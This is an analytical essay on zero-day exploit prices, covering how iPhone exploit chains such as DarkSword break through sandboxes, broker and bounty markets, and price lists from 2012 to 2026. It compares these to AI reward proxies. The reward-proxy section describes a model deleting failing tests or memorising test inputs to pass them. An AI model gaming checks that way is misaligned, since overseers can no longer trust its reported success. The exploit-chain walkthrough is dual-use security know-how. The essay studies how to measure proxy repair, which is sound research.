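# Zero-Day Exploit Prices as a Measure of Software Hardening, and Whether AI Reward Proxies Could Have a Similar Measure

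## What the exploit market sells and what its prices might measure

A zero-day exploit is working code that takes advantage of a software flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Governments use these exploits to get into the phones of criminal suspects, foreign officials, journalists and dissidents. Researchers, middlemen and spyware firms supply the exploits. Advertised prices for attacks that take over a whole phone run to millions of dollars. These prices have risen over the years, and many people in the security industry see this as a sign that phones and browsers are getting harder to attack.

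Developers of AI systems would like a similar sign of progress. They train models against automatic measures of success, the models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the work, and the developers then fix the measure. They have no price list to show whether these fixes are making the measures harder to exploit. Before asking whether they could have one, it helps to know what buyers on the software exploit market are paying for.

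### From a flaw to a full chain

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or method that uses one or more vulnerabilities to achieve an effect, such as reading protected memory. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has had zero days to fix. The word also refers to an exploit built on such a vulnerability. Once the flaw is public or the maker has issued a patch, it becomes an n-day, but exploits for it still work on every device without the patch.

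Turning a vulnerability into a useful exploit can take a lot of work. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that an input that crashes a program may be useless to an attacker, and that an exploit that works on a test machine may still fail against a well-defended target. Modern phones also run apps and web pages inside sandboxes, which isolate a compromised program from the rest of the system. An attacker who wants to control the whole device therefore needs a full chain, a series of exploits in which each one makes the next possible.

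DarkSword is one such chain for the iPhone, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes each step of it. In November 2025, one group used it to target people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat page. The page loaded a hidden frame that fetched the attack code, and redirected visitors to the real Snapchat site so that nothing looked wrong. If a visitor arrived in Chrome, the page reopened itself in Safari, apparently because the group had no exploits for Chrome.

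The attackers got in through a memory error in Safari's JavaScript engine, which let them read and write memory inside the process that handles web pages. To run their own code, they also had to get past pointer authentication, a check in the iPhone's chip that rejects forged code addresses. They did this using a flaw in the component that loads programs. They then controlled one process, but Apple tightly restricts what that process can access.

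The attackers needed two more exploits to get out of the sandbox. A bug in a graphics library got them into Safari's graphics process, which is somewhat less restricted. A memory-management bug then got them into a system media service with wider permissions. From there they attacked the kernel, the core of the operating system, using a flaw that depends on the exact timing of two operations (a race condition). This gave them control of the device's memory, which let spyware copy messages and location history and record from the microphone. The spyware also deleted crash logs to hide evidence of the attack.

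DarkSword uses six vulnerabilities, but only five against any one phone, because two of them are entry flaws for different versions of the operating system. Google lists only three of the six as zero-days at the time of use. The other three were n-days, so even a chain of this class depends partly on owners who update late.

The fake Snapchat page is a one-click attack, which requires the victim to do one thing, such as opening a link. A zero-click attack requires no action. It comes in through something the phone processes by itself, typically an incoming message, so the victim has no chance to be careful. In either case, the attacker must then escape the sandbox and reach the kernel.

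Pointer authentication is a mitigation, a defence that makes vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, from September 2025, describes a more ambitious one. The chip gives each block of memory a secret tag and rejects any request with the wrong tag, so a bug that spills from one block into the next crashes the app instead of helping an attacker break in. Hardening is the broader term for any change that makes software harder to exploit, including patches and rewrites.

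Attackers can sometimes avoid a mitigation instead of defeating it. DarkSword's developers wrote every stage of the exploit chain in JavaScript. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that this spared them from finding vulnerabilities to defeat the iPhone's defences against unsigned binary code. Those defences were presumably expensive for Apple to build, but they added little to the cost of this chain beyond some awkward programming.

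### Who sells and who buys

Google's *Buying Spying* (February 2024) divides the trade into four groups, which Lawfare lists as researchers and exploit developers, brokers and suppliers, commercial surveillance vendors, and government customers. Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Surveillance vendors sell something closer to a finished service, which according to The Record includes the exploit chain, the spyware and the infrastructure to run it. Some agencies also buy exploits to add to their own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* reports, based on the leaked files known as Vault 7, that the CIA had purchased four of its fourteen iPhone exploits. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that the spyware business alone has more than 500 entities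 in over 40 countries.

A researcher who knows nobody in government usually needs a middleman. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studies the trade at the Atlantic Council, told the Lawfare podcast that middlemen also sell to each other, adding a markup each time. Her report, *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), finds that well-connected middlemen in the American market drive up costs and erode trust between buyers and sellers. Some of what a government pays therefore does not reflect how hard the phone was to break.

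A researcher can instead report a vulnerability to the software maker, which pays a reward called a bug bounty so that it can fix the flaw. Apple offers up to $2 million, before bonuses, for an exploit chain that does what the most sophisticated spyware does. What a software maker buys with a bounty is rather different from what a broker buys.

Unlike bounty programs, exploit brokers keep the flaws they buy secret from the software's maker. A bounty report leads to a patch that makes the exploit useless, so a broker's exploits hold their value only while the maker doesn't know about them. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale of U.S. Government Cyber Tools*, of February 2026, describes the Russian broker Operation Zero as offering millions of dollars for exploits and disclosing none of them to the companies whose software they attack. Lasting secrecy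 is also a selling point. In *Shaping The Future of the 0Day Market*, a broker's presentation from 2021, Zapparoli Manzoni boasts that 93 percent of the 125 exploits the broker handled in 2019 were still zero-days ten months later.

Exclusivity hardly arises with a bounty, since the maker means to close the flaw for everyone. In the private market it is a term of the contract. Tsyrklevich

*Hacking Team: a zero-day market case study* examines the leaked emails of an Italian spyware firm. One seller in the emails charged about three times as much for sole use of an exploit as for a shared copy, while a broker took only a fifth off for sharing. Buyers cannot really check that they have sole use. Two researchers may find the same bug independently, and DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure that a capability is theirs alone.

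Buyers also differ in what they require from the seller. For its top categories, Apple plants "target flags" in the operating system, and a researcher captures one to prove how much control the exploit gives. The exploit has to work on the latest hardware and software, but it doesn't have to run undetected on other people's phones for a year, as Hacking Team needed. Tsyrklevich recounts that Hacking Team tested exploits against the advertised targets before accepting them, paid in instalments, and in one case got a free replacement when the software's maker patched the flaw within the warranty period. A sale can also include support. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes how Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker under contracts that included periodic payments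 for follow-on support.

Offer prices, sale prices and production costs therefore need to be distinguished. An offer price is the maximum that a broker or bounty programme says it will pay. A sale price is the amount paid in a recorded deal, and many exploits on brokers' lists never sell. Production cost is the cost of finding a vulnerability and building a working exploit, including failed attempts. Outsiders can see offer prices most easily and rarely see production costs.

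### What "outpacing" could mean

The claim under test is that if attacks cost more each year, hardening is outpacing attackers. Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, a blog post from January 2019, gives an early version of it. The post takes a broker's higher offers as a sign that the targets had become harder to compromise reliably, though it also cites growing demand. Pesoli and colleagues also connect prices with harder platforms, but they insist that production cost alone does not set the price. Even if price does follow difficulty, it is still unclear what hardening would have achieved.

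A higher price might mean that exploits cost more to make. Apple wanted its memory tagging to make spyware attacks based on memory corruption "immensely more expensive" to develop and maintain. Its own attack team tried to rebuild real exploit chains on the protected system and could not restore any of them, even by swapping in new bugs. That is decent evidence that the old methods stopped working, though it comes from the company selling the phone. The test does not show what attackers' next methods will cost, and better tools could bring the cost back down.

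Or it might mean that fewer attackers can afford an exploit, though a higher production cost does not guarantee this, because code is cheap to copy. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) tracks an iPhone exploit kit, with five full exploit chains and 23 exploits in total, through 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance vendor was using it. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on compromised Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not know how the kit passed between these groups, but suspects a market in "second hand" exploits.

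If a chain costs twice as much to make but three groups use it instead of one, the production cost per group falls by a third. This argument is limited because Coruna worked only on iPhone software up to December 2023, so the criminals were attacking people with old versions. A fully updated phone may well have become too expensive for them to attack. The useful quantity here is the cost to exploit, which is the expected spending a stated attacker needs to obtain the first working exploit against a stated target. This cost can be low for a thief using a second-hand kit against an old phone, even while the cost of a new chain rises.

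Higher prices might also mean that fewer attacks succeed, which is what matters most to phone owners, but this link is looser still. One exploit chain can be used against a handful of victims or thousands, depending on who holds it. DarkSword turned up in campaigns in four countries, and in Ukraine its users planted it on genuine websites, where it could reach ordinary visitors. Attackers can also switch to cheaper alternatives, such as the stolen passwords, known vulnerabilities and social engineering that Pesoli and colleagues mention, so a fall in zero-day attacks might leave just as many people compromised. Any count of attacks will also miss expensive exploits that nobody detects.

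### Reward proxies and their repair

A reward proxy is a measurable stand-in for what developers want, which they use to train an AI system. For example, developers who want a model to write correct programs cannot read every program it produces, so they reward it when automated tests pass. If the model can edit the test file, deleting a failing test earns the same reward as fixing the bug, and training will reinforce the deletion. Scoring well on the proxy without achieving what it stands for is called reward hacking. By analogy with software, the trick is an exploit, and the person, team or AI system searching for such tricks is the exploiter.

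Proxy repair means changing the proxy after someone finds an exploit, so that the exploit no longer earns reward. For example, the developers might lock the test file so that the model can't edit it. The model might then write a program that passes every test by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers, but is useless for anything else. The developers then add inputs that the model has not seen, and the search for another exploit continues.

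A list of the exploits found and fixed in a proxy doesn't show whether repair is keeping up, because the list grows whether the proxy has few flaws left or many. After twenty repairs, the easy exploits may be gone, or the supply may be almost unchanged. The DarkSword exploit chain shows the same difficulty in software. Apple patched one of the chain's entry flaws in iOS 18.6, but for phones with that patch the chain had a different memory error in the same JavaScript engine, and the sandbox escapes stayed the same. A list of fixes would record the patch as progress but omit how much work the replacement took, which a defender would most like to know.

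Developers could measure that directly by setting an exploiter of known ability to work again after each repair and recording how many attempts, how much computing time or how much money it needs to find a new exploit. If the same exploiter needs more after each repair, the easy exploits are probably running out. If a stronger model then finds one with a tenth of the effort, repair is falling behind, even though every exploit on the developers' list is still fixed.

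## When an exploit's price reflects the difficulty of making it

The idea of measuring software security with money is older than the million-dollar price lists. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) argued that software companies invested too little in security because customers couldn't tell a secure product from an insecure one. Counting security features didn't help, since every company soon copied its rivals' features. Oracle had promoted its products as "unbreakable", and then people reported new vulnerabilities in them. Schechter wanted to measure security with a number that companies couldn't make up.

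### Cost to break

Schechter's measure is the cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in a system. The idea comes from cryptography, where researchers estimate the cost of defeating a cipher with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. If nobody can break a system for less than $1,000, it is probably strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. Schechter notes in a footnote that this assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That assumption is doubtful for phones, because one exploit chain may work on millions of devices.

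The cost to break is what the job would cost whoever in the world can do it most cheaply, while the cost to exploit is always the cost to a stated attacker.

Nobody can observe this cost directly, but Schechter shows how rewards can bound it. If a company pays $100,000 for a working exploit, the cost to break was at most $100,000, because a criminal could have bought the exploit from the same person at the same price. It was probably lower, since the seller presumably made a profit. The software's maker can estimate a lower bound by offering a reward for every new vulnerability, fixing each one, and waiting until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less than the reward would have a reason to do so, so the lack of reports suggests that the cost is at least as high as the reward.

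The lower limit holds only if capable people know about the reward and trust the company to pay it, and the company fixes everything they report. Schechter also wants the company to accept anonymous reports, so that someone who buys an exploit elsewhere for less than the reward can hand it in and keep the difference.

This reasoning complicates the use of brokers' price lists as a measure of security. A broker's purchase gives only an upper limit on the cost to break. An offer that nobody accepted might give a lower limit, but a price list doesn't show whether anyone accepted. If a broker raises its offer from $1 million to $2 million and then buys an exploit chain at the new price, the upper limit has doubled, but the cost itself may not have changed.

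Even a perfect measure of an exploit's cost would not fully capture the risk to users. *Economics of Software Security* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005), a project summary that Schechter co-wrote, distinguishes a program's security strength from the security risk its users face. The expected cost of finding a vulnerability measures strength. Risk also depends on the number of potential adversaries, so users of a strong product with many adversaries may face more risk than users of a weak one that nobody wants to attack.

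### Bug auctions

A company that offers a large fixed reward will overpay for easy bugs. Schechter's solution is to start low and raise the reward until someone claims it. The researcher who can find a bug most cheaply would like to wait for more money, but risks losing the reward to a rival once it covers the rival's costs. If the best researcher could find the bug for $10,000 and the next best would need $50,000, the payment could end up anywhere between the two. With hundreds of similar researchers the gap would be small, but with only two or three the payment may depend as much on the second-best researcher's costs as on the software.

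*Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) analyses this scheme as an auction with one buyer and many possible sellers. The price rises until a seller accepts it, then drops back to its starting level for the next bug. In one example, the price starts at $100 and reaches $436 after fourteen days without a report.

In auction theory, several factors can change the price while the software stays the same. Testers bear the cost of searching whether or not they find anything, and a newcomer must first spend time learning the product. Those who already know it can search at lower cost in later rounds, which could bring the price down. The number of testers also matters, and Ozment cites work showing that one extra bidder can be worth more to an auctioneer than careful tuning of the rules. Testers might also agree to withhold their reports until the price reaches some minimum. To counter this, Ozment proposes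 keeping the number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure there are no others.

Prices may fall over a series of auctions because of how people bid. Ozment bases this on laboratory experiments by Tibor Neugebauer and Paul Pezanis-Christou, in which bidders were unsure whether they would have a later chance to trade. The growing difficulty of finding bugs could push prices up at the same time, so prices could stay flat even as the software hardens.

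A tester can also get paid twice, by reporting a bug for the reward and then selling it on the black market as an exploit that will work until the patch comes out. A tester who expects this second payment might accept a reward below the cost of the work. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if attackers use the bug before it is patched, but admits that this only helps when the exploit sells for less than the amount withheld.

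The scheme also assumes that some bugs are easier to find than others. Ozment notes that Eric Rescorla had challenged this assumption. If bugs are scattered at random, a tester who finds one has little reason to fear that someone else will, and can wait for the price to rise. The auction then loses the competition that was supposed to tie the price to the cost.

Ozment accepts that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because it also covers risk and the trouble of making a sale, but thinks it is good enough for comparing products. That seems fair for two products tested under the same rules in the same month. Claims that rising prices show hardening depend instead on comparing one product with itself over time. The approximation is much less convincing there, because over ten years the researchers, the buyers and the law can all change.

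### Betting on whether a flaw will turn up

The economist Rainer Böhme looked at other ways of getting information out of a market. In *Vulnerability markets*, a 2005 conference talk, he described the trade in vulnerability information as "neither structured nor liquid". Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) quotes from his comparison of five arrangements: bug challenges, bug auctions, brokers, exploit derivatives and cyber-insurance. He preferred the last two. Derivatives had the advantage of a timely signal, while insurance probably had high transaction costs.

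The brokers in this comparison were clubs that bought vulnerability reports and shared them with paying members. A year's membership cost more than ten times the reward for a report. The reward was therefore a poor guide to how much members valued such information.

TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) describes exploit derivatives, which can be traded without anyone selling an exploit. They come in pairs, with one contract paying out if somebody finds a vulnerability in a program by a certain date and the other paying out if nobody does. If a contract that pays $100 when a flaw is found trades at $30, traders think the chance is roughly 30 percent. Software companies and insurers could buy these contracts to protect themselves, so the price would reflect what many people know.

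That price would still measure the probability that someone finds a flaw, rather than the cost of finding one. The probability depends partly on how many people are looking, so a program that nobody attacks could have a low price even if its flaws are easy to find. The market would also need many traders, which Miller (2007) considers the biggest obstacle in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*. Miller also points out that researchers would struggle to profit from what they know. If a famous bug hunter starts buying contracts that pay out when someone finds a flaw in Oracle's software, other traders will notice and buy them too.

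### What a seller needs before starting

The million-dollar offers come from the private market, where the link between cost and price runs through a team's decision to start work. The team will start only if

p × V ≥ C

where p is the chance that the project produces a working exploit, V is the payment the team can expect if it does, and C is the cost of the attempt. Most of the difficulty is in V, which can be well below the advertised price. A patch can end an exploit's value at any moment, and Miller notes that even one for something unrelated can do so. Buyers can pass some of this risk to the seller by paying in instalments, as Hacking Team did.

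The following figures are illustrative. A broker offers $2 million for a full chain, in four equal quarterly instalments that stop if the software's maker patches any part of it. The first $500,000 arrives on delivery. With a 20 percent risk of a patch each quarter, the team has an 80 percent chance of receiving the second instalment, 64 percent for the third and about 51 percent for the fourth. The expected payment is

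$0.5 million × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) = $1.476 million

A middleman takes 15 percent, which is in line with the 15 to 17 percent that former brokers report in *What Is a Bug Worth?*. That leaves about $1.25 million. If the project has a 40 percent chance of success, the team can afford to spend

0.4 × $1.25 million = $0.50 million

on the attempt. The $2 million offer thus supports a development budget only a quarter as large. A working chain takes two and a half attempts on average, so the production cost, failures included, can be as high as $1.25 million. The other $750,000 or so of the headline price reflects the risk of a patch and the middleman's cut.

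Now suppose the phone maker adds more barriers and the chain grows from three links to five. Each link has a 93 percent chance of surviving a quarter. The chance that all three survive is 0.93³, or about 80 percent, which gives the 20 percent patch risk above. The chance that all five survive is 0.93⁵, or about 70 percent, so the patch risk rises to about 30 percent. The team's expected payment falls from 74 percent of the advertised price to 63 percent. To support the same $0.50 million of development, the offer must rise to about $2.33 million.

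The price has gone up by a sixth without any increase in what the team spends. In practice, a longer chain would probably cost more to build and fail more often. If the chance of success also dropped from 40 to 30 percent, the offer would have to be about $3.1 million. A higher price can therefore come from costlier development, more failed projects or quicker patching, and someone who sees only the price can't tell these causes apart.

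The example probably overstates the seller's patch risk, because it assumes a chain stops working once any link is patched. A team with a replacement for a patched link, such as DarkSword's second entry flaw, would need less compensation for that risk. But a team that can't afford several failures in a row would want more than the calculation gives.

The calculation also assumes a single sale. If an exploit is sold more than once, the price of one copy reveals very little about production cost unless the number of copies sold is also known. Financial Cryptography reports a Kaspersky analyst's account that, in late 2005, two or three Russian groups were apparently charging $4,000 for an exploit of a flaw in how Windows displayed certain images. The article treats that as the price of the vulnerability and suggests that such prices could serve as a proxy for the strength of security. But the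 groups would sell to anyone with the cash, and ten buyers would have brought in $40,000.

### Free entry and scarce skill

The entry condition sets the minimum a team must expect to earn, but the team could earn far more. Price will equal cost only if other people can enter the market when they see a profit.

Suppose an attempt costs $200,000 and the going price would justify spending $500,000. If many teams have the necessary skills, more of them will start work. Buyers can then lower their offers until the expected payment, pV, just covers the cost, C. After that, a lasting rise in price would have to come from higher costs, worse odds or a greater risk of losing the payment.

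Buyers might instead keep the price the same while the extra teams compete for the same sale. Each team's chance of winning falls until the expected profit disappears. The price then reflects the combined spending of all the teams, including those that lose, and an attacker working alone might need to spend much less to make the exploit.

Free entry seems very unlikely for full iPhone exploit chains. The work takes rare skills that take years to learn, and a newcomer also has to find a buyer. If only a few teams can do it, competition doesn't push the price down to the cost of production, and the price can stay near the most that buyers will pay. The difference between that price and the cost is a scarcity premium. This premium may be hard to see even in a company's accounts, because some of it can be recorded as salaries. If an exploit firm doubles its best researcher's salary to stop a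 rival from hiring her, its production cost rises even though the work takes as many hours as before.

An exploit can also sell for less than it cost to make. The money spent on it is already gone, so a seller in a hurry may accept whatever the first buyer offers. Miller explains that sellers are often in a weak position because they have no public prices to go by, no central place to find buyers, and no easy way to prove that an exploit works without giving it away. From the estimates available in 2007, Miller concluded that a fair price for an Internet Explorer flaw might be anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000. With a range that wide, a single sale may reflect the seller's contacts and patience more than the quality of Microsoft's code.

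Exploits aren't interchangeable, so competition does less to make their prices reflect the difficulty of making them. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the exploit developer Mark Dowd says that vulnerabilities aren't like burgers, where each one is the same as the next. Their appeal depends on technical details and on what the customer is trying to do. Two Android exploit chains may therefore sell for very different amounts even if they took the same work to build.

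### A second rich buyer

Demand can raise an exploit's price without any change to the software. Suppose a team can make one exploit chain a year, at a production cost of $1.25 million, and sells it for $2 million to the only government that wants it. If a second government enters the market and is willing to pay $4 million, the first must outbid it or go without, so the price at least doubles.

An outsider who saw only the two prices could easily attribute the increase to hardening, and asking sellers about their costs might not correct the mistake. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a $4 million offer justifies spending about $1 million on each attempt, so teams will take on projects that were previously too expensive. The higher price therefore raises the average cost of the chains on the market. The cost of the cheapest way into the phone, which Schechter wanted to measure, has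 not changed.

Prices can also fail to reflect hardening because buyers can switch to cheaper ways of breaking in when zero-days become too expensive. The most successful hardening would make exploits so expensive that nobody bought them, leaving no sale prices to record.

Pesoli and colleagues bring these influences together in a general price function:

P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

P is the price or value of a product, which could be anything from an unconfirmed bug report to a package with a finished fix. U is its usefulness to the buyer, S is its scarcity, X covers exclusivity and operational constraints, R is legal and disclosure risk, and A is the available substitutes. Production cost isn't a separate term. It affects the price by limiting supply, so hardening would affect the price mainly through S. The rich second government adds demand from a buyer with a high U.

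The function is effectively a checklist, since Pesoli and colleagues don't say how much weight each term has. They present their approach as a practical lens rather than a full theory of the market. Nobody can work out five unknowns from one price. Legal risk alone could make the data much less useful. Shostack + Friends' *Economics of Vulnerabilities* (2006) doubted that prices from a vulnerability market would be much use while the market faced legal threats, although a commenter replied that there were already a dozen places to sell.

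### Telling the explanations apart

To separate these causes, an analyst would need to know how many chains were sold, what they cost to make and how long they lasted. The table shows which way each figure should move if only one cause changes.

| What changed | Price | Chains sold | Same team's work per chain | Time before a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains became harder to build | Up | Down | Up | Same |
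| Patches came faster | Up | Up or down | Same | Down |
| A rich buyer arrived | Up | Up, or same if sellers can't make more | Same | Same |
| Sellers left because of legal risk | Up | Down | Same | Same |

Sales figures would help show whether prices rose because a rich new buyer arrived or because the software became harder to exploit. If prices and sales rise together, higher demand is probably the cause. But sales figures can't distinguish harder software from a loss of sellers, since both leave buyers with fewer exploit chains at higher prices. To separate those two explanations, an analyst needs to know how much work the same team puts into the same kind of chain over time, measured in hours and failed attempts as well as dollars.

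Interpreting exploit sales figures requires knowing how long exploits last. A government that wants constant access to a phone must replace its exploit chain whenever a patch breaks it. If the chain has a 20 percent chance of being patched each quarter, the government needs 0.8 replacements a year on average. If the chance is 30 percent, it needs 1.2. Faster patching could therefore increase sales by half, as long as the government can still afford the replacements. Without data on exploit lifetimes, the extra sales would look like a boom in demand rather than a result of better defence.

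## Published price lists from brokers, 2012 to 2026

Before 2015, outsiders learned exploit prices mostly from journalists. The best-known list appeared in Forbes in March 2012, with a top price of $250,000 for an iPhone exploit. *Forbes says iOS exploits being sold for $250,000* (l33tdawg, 2012) reports that Forbes compiled the list from unnamed sources and that the prices were for exclusive use. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) gives the 2012 range as $100,000 to $250,000 for iPhones and $30,000 to $60,000 for Android phones. It adds that many of the largest deals probably happen in more secretive places.

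The American broker Zerodium published its own list in November 2015. Qamar (2015), in *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*, reports offers of up to $50,000 for Safari, $80,000 for Chrome and $100,000 for Android. Sellers had to give Zerodium sole use of their exploits. Qamar puts the iPhone offer at $150,000, but Reisinger (2016), in *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*, reports that Zerodium tripled it from $500,000 to $1.5 million in September 2016. The $500,000 figure is probably right, since a rise from $150,000 would have been tenfold.

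Zerodium changed its prices twice in 2019. In September, it offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time. *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts* (The Daily Swig) and *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive* (Paganini, 2019) describe the September changes.

By then Zerodium had a public rival, Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates. Cyber Defense Magazine reports that Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a phone exploit chain in 2019, and SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* covers its much higher 2024 offers. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces the Crowdfense list from early 2026, with the same top prices for iPhone and Android chains. The largest offer, up to $20 million for phone exploits, came from the Russian broker Operation Zero and is described by Paganini (2023)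 in *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*.

Many of the later offers require persistence, which means that the attacker keeps control after the phone restarts.

| Target | Buyer and date | Top offer | What the buyer asked for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Various, in Forbes, 2012 | $250,000 | Exclusive use | l33tdawg |
| iPhone | Zerodium, 2015 | $500,000 | Exclusive use | Reisinger |
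| iPhone | Zerodium, Sept 2016 | $1.5 million | Full access to an updated device | Reisinger |
| iPhone | Zerodium, Jan 2019 | $2 million | Zero-click, persistent | SecurityWeek |
| iPhone | Zerodium, Jan 2019 | $1.5 million | One-click, persistent | The Daily Swig |
| iPhone | Zerodium, Sept 2019 | $1 million | One-click, persistent | The Daily Swig |
| iPhone | Crowdfense, 2024 and 2026 | $7 million | Zero-click full chain, exclusive | TrendAI |
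| iPhone or Android | Crowdfense, 2019 | $3 million | Full chain, exclusive | Cyber Defense Magazine |
| iPhone or Android | Operation Zero, Sept 2023 | $20 million | Full chain, for a user outside NATO | SecurityWeek |
| Android | Various, 2012 | $60,000 | No terms given | *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* |
| Android | Zerodium, 2015 | $100,000 | Exclusive use | Qamar |
| Android | Zerodium, Sept 2016 | $200,000 | Similar to the iPhone exploit | Reisinger |
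| Android | Zerodium, Sept 2019 | $2.5 million | Zero-click full chain, persistent | The Daily Swig |
| Android | Crowdfense, 2024 and 2026 | $5 million | Zero-click full chain, exclusive | TrendAI |
| Chrome | Zerodium, 2015 | $80,000 | Exclusive use | Qamar |
| Chrome | Zerodium, Jan 2019 | $500,000 | Chrome on Android | SecurityWeek |
| Chrome | Crowdfense, 2024 and 2026 | $3 million | One-click full chain | TrendAI |
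| Safari | Zerodium, 2015 | $50,000 | Exclusive use | Qamar |
| Safari | Zerodium, Sept 2016 | $80,000 | No terms given | Reisinger |
| Safari | Crowdfense, 2024 and 2026 | $3.5 million | One-click full chain | TrendAI |
| WhatsApp, iMessage, SMS | Zerodium, Jan 2019 | $1 million | Running code remotely | SecurityWeek |
| WhatsApp, iMessage | Zerodium, Sept 2019 | $1.5 million | Zero-click, without persistence | Paganini |
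| WhatsApp, iMessage | Crowdfense, 2024 | $5 million | No terms given | Pesoli and colleagues |
| SMS or MMS | Crowdfense, 2024 | $9 million | Zero-click full chain | SecurityWeek |

These are all offer prices. Tech Monitor quotes the researcher Max Smeets as saying it is hard to know what brokers really pay. Some offers are also advertisements. *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* describes a new buyer, IRIS C2, whose website offers payouts of up to $7 million to attract recruits.

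### How fast the top iPhone offer rose

From the Forbes list to Crowdfense's 2024 offer, the top price for an iPhone exploit rose by a factor of

$7,000,000 ÷ $250,000 = 28

Spread evenly over twelve years, that is

28^(1/12) − 1 ≈ 0.32

or about 32 percent a year before inflation. The arithmetic is simple, but the two prices come from different buyers and probably pay for different things.

The Forbes figure was for an unspecified kind of iPhone exploit, while Crowdfense's $7 million is for a zero-click chain, which buyers pay much more for. In 2024, Crowdfense offered half as much, $3.5 million, for a one-click chain through Safari. The increase from the Forbes figure to that price is 14-fold, or about 25 percent a year. Zerodium's September 2019 list had the same two-to-one ratio between zero-click and one-click iPhone chains.

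The change of buyers matters too. The 28-fold rise breaks down into four steps:

2 × 4 × 1.5 × 2.33 ≈ 28

The price doubled between the Forbes list and Zerodium's first list. Zerodium then raised its offer fourfold by January 2019. The factor of 1.5 reflects a change of broker rather than a rise over time, because Zerodium offered $2 million and Crowdfense $3 million in the same year. Crowdfense's own increase accounts for the remaining factor of 2.33.

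Following a single broker avoids such jumps. *Exploit Brokers and Offensive Cyber Operations* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022) uses one broker's maximum quoted prices. The result still depends heavily on which broker and years an analyst picks.

| Series | First price | Last price | Multiple | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, Forbes 2012 to Crowdfense 2024 | $250,000 | $7 million | 28 | 32% |
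| iPhone, Zerodium only, 2015 to 2023 | $500,000 | $2 million | 4 | 19% |
| iPhone, Zerodium only, 2016 to 2023 | $1.5 million | $2 million | 1.3 | 4% |
| iPhone, Crowdfense only, 2019 to 2024 | $3 million | $7 million | 2.3 | 18% |
| iPhone, Crowdfense only, 2024 to 2026 | $7 million | $7 million | 1 | 0% |
| Android, 2012 to Crowdfense 2024 | $60,000 | $5 million | 83 | 45% |

Zerodium's growth rate falls from 19 percent to 4 if the series starts one year later, because two thirds of the increase came in September 2016. Seven weeks earlier, according to Fortune (2016), the Texas broker Exodus Intelligence began offering up to $500,000, as much as Zerodium was then paying for an iPhone exploit. Apple had also just announced its first bug bounty, with a maximum of $200,000. Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, attributed the new price to the difficulty of breaking into iOS 10, then the latest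 iPhone software. He may be right, but new competition for the same researchers would also have been a good reason to pay more.

A series of the highest offer in the market has a further upward bias because it follows whichever broker offers the most at the time. When one broker stops raising its prices, the series moves on to another. It can also rise as more brokers start publishing lists, even if none of them ever changes a price.

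### When Android overtook the iPhone

The clearest test of the hardening explanation comes from September 2019, when prices for Android and iPhone exploits moved in opposite directions. In January of that year, Zerodium had raised its top iPhone offer from $1.5 million to $2 million. In September it added a persistent zero-click chain for Android to its list at $2.5 million, left the equivalent iPhone chain at $2 million, and cut the one-click iPhone chain from $1.5 million to $1 million.

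CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) instead reports that the zero-click iPhone price fell by $500,000. This looks like a mix-up with the cut to the one-click chain, since SecurityWeek had already reported the $2 million zero-click offer in January.

Bekrar's explanation fits the idea that prices follow difficulty. In Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market*, he says that so many researchers were working on the iPhone full time that they had "absolutely destroyed iOS security and mitigations". Zerodium was receiving so many iPhone chains that it was starting to refuse some. He says Android was improving with every release, and full chains for it had become very hard and slow to build.

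If he is right, the lower iPhone price was a useful warning that attackers were making progress, but it does not necessarily mean that Apple's defences had weakened. Both lists came out while iOS 12 was the current iPhone software, and Bekrar mainly describes an increase in the number of people attacking it. Twice as many researchers could produce twice as many chains, lowering the price, even if each chain took as much work as before. A government with its own team would then find the iPhone no easier to break into.

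The glut doesn't explain every price change on the list. Bekrar told Vice that the surplus consisted mostly of Safari and iMessage chains, yet Zerodium raised its offer for a zero-click iMessage exploit, which requires no action from the victim, from $1 million to $1.5 million. On the same day, it halved its offer for a one-click iMessage exploit to $500,000, according to The Daily Swig.

A comment by Zapparoli Manzoni, then Crowdfense's director, may explain this. He told Vice that there were more iPhone chains on the market but that not all of them were "intelligence-grade". A surplus of ordinary chains would push down the one-click price but leave a shortage of the attacks governments most wanted.

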